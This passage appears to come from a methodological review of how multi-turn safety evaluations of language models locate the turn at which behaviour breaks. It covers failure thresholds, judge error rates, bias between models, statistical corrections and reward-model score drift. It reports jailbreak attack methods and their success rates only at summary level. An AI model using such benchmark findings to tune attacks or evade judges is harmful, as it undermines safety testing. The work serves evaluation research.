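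The threshold can also change which set of forbidden goals looks harder for models to resist. Wang and colleagues took half of their goals from AdvBench and half from JailbreakBench, two older benchmarks. Under gradual escalation, models fully complied on 25% of the AdvBench goals and 32% of the JailbreakBench goals. When partial compliance was also counted, the figures were 77% and 68%.

A middle category doesn't always make this much difference. In the medical conversations of Jamil and Schmitt, counting partial disclosures as unsafe raises the any-turn unsafe rate only from 71.6% to 78.7%.

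Partial help can also have different causes. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models with single prompts about biological research. One group of models often complied only partly with prompts about research that could be misused, but just 32.4% of their 540 partly compliant replies had a safety-related reason. The rest may have been incomplete for reasons unrelated to caution. Whatever the cause, partly compliant replies count as failures under a broad threshold but not under a narrow one.

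### Testing several thresholds

*SaFeR-Steer* checks whether its main survival result depends on the threshold by repeating the analysis with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on its scale of -3 to 3, where 2 is the usual setting. The second column gives the mildest kind of reply that counts as a failure under the judge's rubric, and the last two give estimated survival to turn 10.

| Failure is a score below | Mildest reply that fails | Base model | Trained model |
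|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mildly harmful guidance | 9% | 80% |
| 1 | Bare refusal | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | "No" with no alternative or context | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | Correct refusal with a lecture | 2% | 42% |

The trained model stays far ahead at every threshold, so the conclusion that training helped doesn't depend on choosing 2. But what counts as a break changes with the threshold. Only at a threshold of 0, in the first row, are breaks limited to harmful replies. At the usual threshold of 2, an estimated 29% of the trained model's dialogues break by turn 10, compared with 20% at 0. Nearly a third of its breaks at 2 therefore come from dialogues whose worst reply was an unhelpful refusal. At a threshold of 3, a dialogue can break because the model refused correctly but moralized.

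The scale has seven levels, so there are six possible thresholds. The researchers left out two, -1 and -2, which would count only significantly or extremely harmful replies. Someone worried about serious harm would most want to see results at these two thresholds.

This is weak evidence about closely matched models because the gap is so large. The trained model leads by 40 to 71 points, so it could stay ahead under almost any reasonable change to the threshold. But its own survival falls from 80% in the first row to 42% in the last. If a rival started at 72% and fell by 25 points over the same range, it would start eight points behind and finish five points ahead.

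A second sweep in *SaFeR-Steer* includes a closer competitor, a training method called SaFeR-VLM. This sweep varies the average safety and helpfulness scores a dialogue needs to pass, instead of the score at which it counts as broken. On the larger model, SaFeR-Steer led by 6.6 points at the most lenient setting, 9.7 at the usual one and 7.6 at the most demanding. This is better evidence that the ranking is stable, but the sweep doesn't measure when conversations break.

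The sweep also averages over five test sets. On one of them, at the usual setting, an older method called SPA-VL beat SaFeR-Steer by 55.6% to 53.4%. The threshold is most likely to matter when the difference is this small, and an average over all five sets can't show whether the difference reverses.

Agreement across thresholds doesn't amount to repeated confirmation, because every row of a sweep uses the same conversations and the same judge. If the judge is biased toward one model's style, that bias may affect the results at every threshold.

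### What a stopped conversation can still show

The stopping rule limits which thresholds researchers can apply afterward. Wang and colleagues end a run only at full compliance and keep the label of every reply, so their records can also be scored with the broad threshold. This gives the same result as choosing that threshold from the start, because the stopping rule can't affect the replies before full compliance.

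A test that stops at the first partial failure can't show when the model would have failed fully. Under the narrower threshold, which counts only full failures, the conversation is censored at that turn. Counting it as a conversation in which the model never failed fully would make the model look safer than it is. Kaplan-Meier estimation can't correct for this censoring, because a model that has just given partial help is probably closer to full failure than one that is still refusing.

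Tang and colleagues also stop only at a narrow threshold, a score of 0, and their published averages suggest that a broader one would change the results. On false assumptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mean break turn of 6.0 and an area under the strength curve of 0.13. This means it gave about five replies per conversation before a collapse, with an average score of about 2.6. Since those replies score from 1 to 4, at least about one in five must have scored 2 or lower. A score of 2 marks a soft or conditional concession, so a threshold of 2 would have placed at least some of Gemini's breaks earlier.

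Even these records don't allow a narrower definition. For example, a reader couldn't count a collapse only if the model repeats the false belief in its next reply, because there is no next reply to check.

The effect of the threshold is less clear when one model ends the conversation and another scores it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool for automated tests of model behavior, lets the model playing the user end a conversation once it has drawn out the behavior. A separate judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and a score of 7 or more counts as showing the behavior. A conversation that scored an 8 might have reached a 10 if it had continued, so raising the threshold to 10 could undercount the most severe cases. The model playing the user could also stop too soon, leaving a score of 5 that might have become a 7, and then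 even the original threshold would miss a failure.

### Choosing a threshold from human labels

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to take it from the judge's instructions. Cao and colleagues take their cutoff of 7 from a five-level rubric that describes the lowest three levels as insufficiently safe. Readers can check whether they agree with the descriptions. This method works only if the judge applies the rubric as written.

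Another method is to choose the threshold that best reproduces human labels. *SafeAtlas-VL* does this with the F1 score, where a benchmark has a separate set of labeled examples for the purpose. Count the unsafe items that a threshold catches (TP), the safe items that it wrongly flags (FP) and the unsafe items that it misses (FN). Then

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score (1 means no errors) on the labeled examples and keep it fixed for the test.

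The best threshold by this measure depends on how common unsafe replies are. Suppose a broad threshold catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, while a narrow threshold catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%.

| Share of replies that are unsafe | F1 with broad threshold | F1 with narrow threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The broad threshold works better when half of the replies are unsafe, and the narrow one works better when few are. Unsafe replies often become more common in later turns, so the better threshold can change during a conversation. Using a different threshold for each turn might fit the labels better, but a model could then appear to break at turn 4 because the threshold changed there, so a single threshold is preferable for locating a break, even if it is imperfect.

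A threshold may also stop working when the data change. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) studied scores for harmful intent taken from models' internal states. On new kinds of prompts, the scores could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones even when the old threshold no longer separated them well, partly because the proportion of harmful prompts had changed. After the researchers adjusted for that change, the old threshold had an F1 of 0.790 on one new dataset, almost equal to the best possible threshold's 0.796. Other shifts remained, so a threshold tuned on one benchmark needs to be rechecked on the next.

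All of this assumes that people agree on the labels. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, two native speakers had a kappa of 0.586 when they sorted replies into two categories, but only 0.286 with four. Wang and colleagues found that people agreed more when separating any compliance from refusal (the broad threshold, kappa 0.69) than when separating full compliance from everything else (the narrow threshold, 0.56), so they prefer the broad threshold as their main measure. Their case isn't strong, since only 50 replies had two human labels, and their automated judge agreed with people slightly better at the narrow threshold (0.61, compared with 0.57).

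Judges also differ more about which replies fully comply than about which ones aren't refusals. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), eight automated judges labeled replies from one small model, and the highest rate of full compliance was 38.5 times the lowest. Leaving out a few small judges reduced that ratio to 2.8. Among the remaining judges, the share of replies that weren't refusals ranged from 30.0% to 42.2%, a ratio of 1.4. Results therefore seem easier to reproduce with a different judge when the threshold is broad. That doesn't make a broad threshold the right one, because judges can agree about a distinction that matters less.

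Labels for whole conversations or final replies may not help locate a break. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, had clinicians label both individual turns and final replies in the same conversations. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.64 for the final replies but about 0.03 for the individual turns, which is barely better than chance. The researchers withdrew their analysis of how replies worsened from turn to turn. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because there were no reliable turn labels to match.

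### Weighing the two errors

F1 gives missed failures and false alarms the same weight, but their costs can be very different. If a judge's score can be converted into a reliable probability that a reply is unsafe, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

flag the reply if probability ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. The formula is easy to apply to a monitor that interrupts conversations, because a company can estimate how much harm an interruption does. In a benchmark, an error affects the comparison between models, and nobody can estimate how much that matters without knowing how people will use the results.

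*THRD* (2026) is a defense that gives conversations a running risk score. At a threshold of 1, it missed fewer than 3% of attacks but flagged nearly all harmless queries. At a threshold of 2, it flagged fewer than 20% of harmless queries.

The threshold also affects when the defense flags an attack. At the first turn, about 86% of attack conversations scored between 2 and 4, so a threshold of 2 would flag most of them then. A threshold of 4 would flag at most 14% at the first turn, but 69% of conversations scored at least 4 by the second. An earlier flag isn't necessarily more accurate, because the opening messages were designed to look harmless. A flag at turn 1 may be a correct guess based on very little evidence.

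### Reporting a range

When neither labels nor the consequences of errors determine the threshold, researchers can report results at several. Gupta and colleagues offer the average score as an alternative to the share of conversations scoring 7 or above. The average avoids a sharp cutoff, but many mild cases can raise it as much as a few severe ones.

On 40 transcripts, their preferred judge agreed with human labels more consistently for low scores (1 to 3) and high scores (7 to 10) than for those in between. When they repeated 50 scenarios five times each, scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages. Moving the threshold from 7 to 6 would therefore add cases that are harder to judge and harder to reproduce.

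*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over several turns, recommends publishing the score of every reply. A more compact option is to list the first turn at which each conversation reached each level of severity. In the earlier example, model A reached partial help at turn 2 and never reached full help, while model B reached both at turn 6. Readers can use this list to calculate the any-turn unsafe rate and the survival curve at every threshold. Researchers still need to name their main threshold before seeing the results, because having results for every threshold makes it easy to pick the one that favors a particular model.

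## How do the judge's errors move the measured break?

Even when researchers fix the threshold in advance, the judge will misclassify some replies. Calling a safe reply unsafe is a false flag, and calling an unsafe reply safe is a miss. In a single-question test, one mistake changes one result out of hundreds. In a 25-turn conversation, the judge has up to 25 chances to raise a false flag, and one is enough for the conversation to be counted as a break.

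### Small errors add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share f of safe replies, each independently of the others. If a model gives K replies and all of them are safe, the chance of a false break is

1 - (1 - f)^K

If the judge wrongly flags 2% of turns (f = 2%), the chance of at least one false flag is 18% over 10 turns and 40% over 25. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to repeated attempts at one request. With a 1% error rate and 50 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 39.5%.

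They also asked Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, and scored the answers with a language-model judge and a keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. With one attempt per request, neither judge found a success. After 100 attempts, the keyword check found at least one success for every request, and the language-model judge found one for 50% of requests. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%. If the manual review is roughly right, most of the language-model judge's increase was real, but more than half of the keyword check's increase was error.

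False flags move the measured break earlier, while misses move it later or remove it. Suppose a model gives its first unsafe reply at turn 6 of a ten-turn conversation, and the judge has a 2% false-flag rate and a 10% miss rate.

| Measured break turn | Only turn 6 is unsafe | Every reply from turn 6 on is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Before turn 6 | 10% | 10% |
| Turn 6 | 81% | 81% |
| Turns 7 to 10 | 1% | 9% |
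| No break | 8% | 0% |

If the model stays unsafe, a miss usually delays the break by one turn. If the model recovers, a miss usually erases the break.

False flags make the measured break too early most often for models that last longest, because the judge has more replies to flag wrongly before the real break. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good replies, the chance of placing a break too early is 10% for a break at turn 6, which follows five good replies, and 32% for a break at turn 20, which follows 19. False flags also make models look more alike. If two models truly break in 10% and 20% of 25-turn conversations, the same judge will report breaks in about 46% and 52% of them, assuming it catches every real break.

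For collapse rates, the judge's errors also affect which conversations are included. A false flag at turn 1 excludes a conversation that began safely. A miss at turn 1 includes one that began unsafely, and the next unsafe reply then counts as a collapse.

### Errors cluster within conversations

The judge's errors within a conversation are unlikely to be independent. The replies all come from one model and usually concern one subject, so whatever caused one error will probably come up again.

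In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 single replies from two Llama models and found mistakes tied to the topic. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scored each reply without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, so it might flag one refusal after another in a long conversation about bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 unsafe replies it missed were responses to misinformation requests. It could miss every unsafe reply in a conversation about fake news.

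The judge's errors affect fewer conversations when they cluster. Suppose the judge still flags 2% of safe replies overall, but all the false flags fall in 4% of conversations, where it flags half the replies. Over 25 turns, only about 4% of safe conversations would then have a false break, instead of the 40% expected if errors were independent. Those false breaks would mostly come in the first two turns. With a 2% false-flag rate, the share of safe conversations with a false break could be anywhere from 2%, if the judge flags every reply in a few conversations, to 50%, if it never flags the same conversation twice. The error rate per reply therefore isn't enough to calculate how many measured breaks are false.

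### How often judges are wrong

A false-flag rate of 2% is realistic when most replies are easy to judge. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, where most replies contained an explicit refusal, Llama Guard 3 flagged 20 of the 992 replies that a human had labeled as failed attacks and missed 3 of the 48 labeled as successes.

Judges err more often on harder replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labeled replies. JailbreakQR has 400 replies, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 and no refusals, so more of its cases are ambiguous. Five of the methods rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five to isolate the effect of the method.

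JADES was the most accurate method on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. It splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on JailMeter-Eva, but only 65% of the replies it flagged were real successes. JailbreakQR comes from the same paper as JADES, which could favor that method, but JADES also led on JailMeter-Eva, which comes from a competitor's paper.

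*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test by an industry consortium, has the highest error rates. Its group of automated judges missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. MLCommons deliberately accepted more false flags to keep misses low, which is reasonable for a single-turn test like this one but would be a poor choice for locating a break. The error rates are also uncertain, because only one person labeled each of the 859 comparison replies, except for the first 40, which nine people labeled with an agreement of 0.88.

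| Judge and replies tested | False-flag rate | False break in 10 turns | False break in 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, mostly refusals | 2.0% | 18% | 40% |
| JADES, JailMeter-Eva | 3.9% | 33% | 63% |
| JADES, JailbreakQR | 5.8% | 45% | 78% |
| JailbreakBench, JailMeter-Eva | about 12% | 71% | 96% |
| MLCommons judges | 37.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns apply the formula for independent errors to error rates measured on single replies. They probably overstate the problem, because errors cluster and many replies in an ordinary conversation are easier to judge than replies to an attack. Still, an accuracy above 90% on single replies is not enough to reliably identify the turn at which behavior breaks.

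### When one judge favors one model

Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with an equation for the expected measured rate:

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 - true rate)

The detection rate is the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches. In their example, two models each have a true attack success rate of 0.50, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply the following error rates:

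| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-flag rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge flags model B's replies more readily, whether they are safe or not. The extra detections offset the extra false flags, so the judge's accuracy is equal for both models and doesn't reveal the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues give a real example from Claude 2.1. Two judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behavior of that model as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

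Wan and colleagues found that classifiers' errors differed between models enough to change which model looked safer. Based on human labels, the attack success rate was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too small a difference to separate the models. With OpenAI's moderation classifier, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look much less safe. With the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, they were 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 3 look safer, though this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly in replies to misinformation requests. One of the researchers assigned all the human labels, and another person might have labeled some replies differently.

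Unequal false-flag rates could matter even more in a conversation. The moderation classifier wrongly flagged about 2.2% of Llama 2's harmless replies and 6.9% of Llama 3's. If the errors were independent and these rates held at every turn, two models that gave only harmless replies would appear to break in 20% and 51% of ten-turn conversations.

MLCommons grades models by dividing their unsafe rates by that of a reference model. This is meant to cancel the judge errors common to all of them, but it can't do so fully, even when the judge's error rates are the same for every model. With the published error rates, true unsafe rates of 5% and 20% would be measured as about 40% and 47%, so a true ratio of 4 would be measured as about 1.2.

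### Different instructions, different judges

The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to label six models' replies to 400 HarmBench requests.

Across 12 versions of the judge's prompt, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Wording seems to matter more than structure, meaning whether the prompt told the judge to assess each claim separately or to give one overall verdict. Versions with the same structure and framing still differed by an average of 10.8 points per model, compared with 13.4 points across all 12.

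Much of this variation comes from copyright requests, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The study is therefore strong evidence that wording matters when people could reasonably disagree about the harm, but weaker evidence that it matters for requests about weapons or crime.

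The rankings were more stable than the rates. With a single judge model, Kendall's tau between pairs of prompts averaged 0.89, meaning that slightly less than one of the 15 model pairs switched order on average. With three judge models, it fell to 0.74, or about two pairs. But each judge model used a different subset of the prompts, so the lower figure reflects both the judge and the wording. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts with the single judge. Most of the reversals involved models with similar rates.

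These tests were single-turn, so they don't show how far the wording of the judge's prompt would move a break turn. The effect could be large. If a new prompt raised the false-flag rate from 1% to 3% per turn, the chance of a false break over 25 turns would rise from 22% to 53%, assuming independent errors.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, provide evidence from multi-turn tests. They ran five published attack methods on four models and compared two ways of counting successes. One used the judge that came with each method, and the other required three judges to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

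| Attack method | Own judge | All three judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% |

FITD looks stronger than Crescendo when scored by its own judge, but much weaker when all three judges must agree. The ranking of the models barely changes. Across five methods and six pairs of models, requiring agreement reversed one of the 30 comparisons and turned another into a tie. A poor choice of judge may therefore distort a comparison of attacks more than a comparison of models, at least when every model faces the same attack and judge and the models differ as much as these did.

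This comparison had no human labels, so we can't tell whether 17.6% or 86.8% is closer to the truth. The lower figure may be too low if a method stopped as soon as its own lenient judge reported success, before it could produce a reply that would have passed all three judges.

### One reply or the whole conversation

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge with and without the conversation history. It measured agreement with human ratings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order. On a benchmark of longer conversations, the history raised the correlation for individual turns from 0.57 to 0.66. On conversations with planted contradictions and changes of topic, it raised the average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.60.

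The history does seem to help, but how much is uncertain. The planted failures came from only six hand-built conversations, and the ratings cover quality and consistency, not safety. At least one of the paper's statistics also appears to be wrong. The paper reports a tau of 0.73 between a language-model judge's ranking of six models and the human ranking, but the scores it lists give 0.33.

The user message shown to the judge with a reply can affect the verdict as much as the history does. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks and defenses, gave HarmBench's judge the same saved replies twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised version the model had received. The measured rate of harmful replies differed by 71 to 87 points. In a conversation, the original goal and the latest message are often very different, so a study should state which one its judge sees.

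A judge can also read the finished transcript once and give a single verdict. With only one decision per conversation, false flags don't accumulate over turns in the same way. Deng and colleagues judge safety this way and instruct the judge not to let a later correction excuse an earlier unsafe reply. But a single verdict doesn't show at which turn the behavior broke.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a judge that reads the whole conversation, lists every turn that proposes an answer and marks each answer right or wrong. The judge also copies exact words from the conversation, so researchers can find the turn even if the judge miscounts. The same format would work for unsafe replies, although a judge that has seen the ending might still read too much into the early turns.

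Judges sometimes return no usable verdict, and researchers have to decide how to count those turns. Treating them as safe can delay the measured break, and treating them as unsafe can create a false one. Zhang excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that were unreadable. Deng and colleagues never count a missing verdict as a success, so a judge's technical failure lowers a model's safety score.

### Correcting for known errors

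If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the equation from Chouldechova and colleagues for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate - false-flag rate) / (detection rate - false-flag rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If the measured rate is 30%, the false-flag rate is 5% and the detection rate is 85%, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or about 31%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the false-flag and detection rates from human-labeled replies.

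The correction works only if the judge can tell safe replies from unsafe ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the detection rate to exceed the false-flag rate. When the two rates are close, the correction's denominator is small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. It also points out that using one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge errs at the same rates on all of them.

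When that assumption is false, the correction can make a comparison worse. In the example with two equally safe models, correcting with each model's own error rates brings both measured rates back to 0.50. But if researchers use the average of the two models' error rates, the corrected rates are 0.38 and 0.62, and the false difference grows from 14 points to 23.

The correction can also fail when the judge's error rates were measured on replies that aren't similar to the ones being scored. In the MLCommons benchmark, the measured unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%. If its judges really flagged 37.9% of safe replies, the measured rate could not have been below 37.9%, and the formula gives an impossible true rate of -42%. Most likely, the human-labeled replies were harder to judge than those in the benchmark.

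For an any-turn unsafe rate, the formula needs error rates for whole conversations. Calculating them from the rate per reply requires assumptions about how errors cluster and a very precise estimate of that rate. Suppose a human check of 100 safe replies finds two false flags. The 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate runs from 0.24% to 7.04%. Over 25 turns, the chance of a false break could be anywhere from 6% to 84%, even if errors are independent. A better method is to have people label complete conversations and measure the judge's error rates on those. Even a perfect correction of the any-turn rate doesn't identify which breaks are false or where the missed ones occurred.

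### Requiring two flagged turns in a row

A simple way to reduce false breaks is to count a break only when the judge flags two consecutive replies. If errors are independent and the false-flag rate is 2%, the chance of a false break over 25 turns falls from 40% to 0.9%. In the earlier eight-score example, where the judge flagged turns 4, 6 and 7, the break would move from turn 4 to turn 6.

Requiring two flags in a row helps much less when the judge's errors cluster in a few conversations. If the judge flags half the replies in 4% of safe conversations, nearly all of those conversations will contain two flags in a row within 25 turns, so the false-break rate will stay at about 4%.

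The rule also misses real failures. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe replies would flag both replies in an unsafe pair only 81% of the time, and a single unsafe reply between two safe ones would never count. That would matter in Munnangi and Savage's medical conversations, where most completely wrong answers weren't followed by another. The rule also can't confirm a break at the final turn. It suits a study of lasting changes in behavior, but it is a bad choice when one dangerous reply is enough to cause harm.

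### Using several judges

Several judges help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n - 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. The panel did no better than its best member, within the margin of error, and did 6.5 points worse on a second dataset.

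*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 combinations of judge model and prompt and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still outperformed each of its members. Judges from the same model family had more similar errors (a correlation of 0.53) than judges from different families (0.34), so adding another family is probably more useful than adding another prompt. Neither study tested safety verdicts in conversations, but both give good reason not to count three agreeing judges as three independent confirmations.

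A voting rule that requires every judge to flag a reply reduces false flags but increases misses. If three judges each independently miss 10% of unsafe replies, this rule will miss about 27% of them. Judges may also agree that a conversation broke but disagree about when, so researchers need to report whether the judges must flag the same turn.

### Checking the break turn by hand

Researchers often validate a judge on a sample of individual replies, as physicians did for Jamil and Schmitt's judge. To check the break turn itself, a person should confirm that the flagged reply is unsafe, read the earlier replies for unsafe ones the judge missed, and read some conversations in which the judge found no break.

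Checking only the flagged replies takes much less work and may remove most of the error. Suppose 10% of ten-turn conversations really break, and the judge catches all of those breaks but also wrongly flags 2% of the other replies. It will report breaks in about 26% of conversations, and more than 60% of those conversations never broke. A person can go through each conversation's flagged replies in order until they confirm one or run out. This catches every false flag that would have set the break turn, but it doesn't find breaks the judge missed.

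Human labels have limits too. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. In *DistressBench*, clinicians barely agreed on individual turns. At least two people should therefore mark the break turn independently, without seeing the judge's answer. The study should report how often they chose the same turn and how far apart they were when they didn't. If two people typically differ by three turns, a one-turn difference between models is weak evidence that the models break at different points.

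## Can reward-model scores be compared from one turn to the next?

Developers train most reward models only to compare replies to the same prompt, but the prompt changes at every turn of a conversation. Reward-model scores may therefore be unsuitable for rules that look for a fall from one turn to the next, even though a reward model gives each reply a number instead of a safe-or-unsafe label.

### What the training leaves open

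To collect training data, developers show people two replies to one prompt and ask which is better. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred reply, y_l for the other one, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, assumes that

P(y_w is preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

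If two responses to the same prompt have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training minimizes the average of -log σ(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)), where r is the score, x is the prompt, y_w is the response a person chose, and y_l is the one they rejected. This makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model.

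Only the difference between the two scores matters here. Suppose we add an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the reply:

[r(x, y_w) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_l) + c(x)] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)

The constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so it changes neither the predicted choices nor the training loss. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that the standard accuracy tests can't detect the constant either, because they also compare replies to the same prompt.

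In a conversation, the prompt at turn t is everything up to and including the user's latest message. Call it x_t. The measured fall from one turn to the next then contains an extra term, c(x_(t-1)) - c(x_t), that has nothing to do with the model's behavior. Here are the scores that two reward models might give to the same replies:

| | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1: actual reply | 4 | 1 |
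| Reward model 1: alternative reply | 2 | -1 |
| Reward model 2: actual reply | 4 | 4 |
| Reward model 2: alternative reply | 2 | 2 |

Both sets of scores put the actual reply two points above the alternative at each turn, so they fit the human choices equally well. But between the two turns, scores fall by three points in the first set and do not fall in the second.

The same ambiguity exists wherever people use the Bradley-Terry model. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) ranks a fixed set of items and removes the ambiguity by requiring their scores to sum to zero. One such condition is enough when the comparisons link all the items. But reward-model training never compares replies to different prompts, so each prompt would need its own condition.

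The constant cancels when two models reply to exactly the same history, as in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, so we can compare their scores at that turn. It doesn't cancel when we measure how far a score has fallen since an earlier turn or apply one fixed threshold to every turn.

### How much the context moves the score

Training doesn't determine the constant, but the constant might still vary little between prompts in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this on 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated replies. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores from six reward models, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings of the same replies. On average, people found the replies to one prompt about as helpful as the replies to another.

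Replies to longer prompts also got lower scores. When the researchers split the prompts at the median length, all 17 scorers (14 reward models and three general-purpose language models) gave lower scores to replies in the longer half, by 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations. The human ratings differed by only 0.06. Most of the longer prompts were multi-turn conversations. This compares different conversations, not successive turns of one, but it suggests that a model's scores could fall as a conversation grows even if its replies stay equally good.

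Another test scored the final reply in each of 163 multi-turn conversations twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the last user message before it. The score changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the scorer. Some of that change is justified, since a good answer to a follow-up may make little sense without the earlier question.

Some developers train reward models to predict a numerical rating for each reply, which does penalize a wrong constant. This seems to reduce the problem but not solve it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with each method, the between-prompt share was 33% with ratings and 54% with Bradley-Terry. But the share still ranged from 34% to 57% in the three released models they tested that had learned from ratings.

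### Noise in a difference

Even if the constants were all equal, scores would still vary for reasons unrelated to quality. A trained reward model gives the same text almost exactly the same score each time, so noise here means the effect of details that shouldn't matter. In *Poolwise*, rewording the user's prompt changed a reply's score by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations.

If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variances add, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of

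√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

A rule that flags any drop of at least 1.5 points then gives a false alarm when noise alone lowers the score by at least 2.12 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens on 1.7% of transitions. A ten-turn conversation has nine transitions, so if they were independent, about 14% of such conversations would have at least one false alarm.

Adjacent differences aren't independent, because each score appears in two of them. If noise makes the score at turn 4 too low, the fall from turn 3 looks too large, and the next change looks like a recovery. The correlation between adjacent falls is -0.5. The chance of two false alarms in a row is therefore at most about one in 90,000, compared with one in 3,500 if the differences were independent. The chance of at least one false alarm rises only slightly, from 14.3% to 14.5%.

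Comparing every later turn with the opening reply makes all nine differences depend on the same opening score. If that score is too high by chance, every later reply looks worse. About 10% of conversations would have at least one false alarm, but those would tend to have several.

The noise may also persist from turn to turn, because successive contexts contain most of the same text. If errors in neighboring scores have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 × √(2(1 - ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.5, and the rule fires falsely on 0.13% of transitions. The 14% figure could therefore be far too high, and finding out requires measuring false alarms on real conversations.

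### How reliable are the scores?

In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether replies with high scores are better. They generated 256 replies to each prompt, had GPT-4 rate them, and divided the average rating of the quarter that the reward model scored highest by the average rating of all the replies. A reward model that chose at random would get 1. On 100 prompts with one reply to score, perfect selection would have given 1.18, and the ten reward models got between 1.03 and 1.06.

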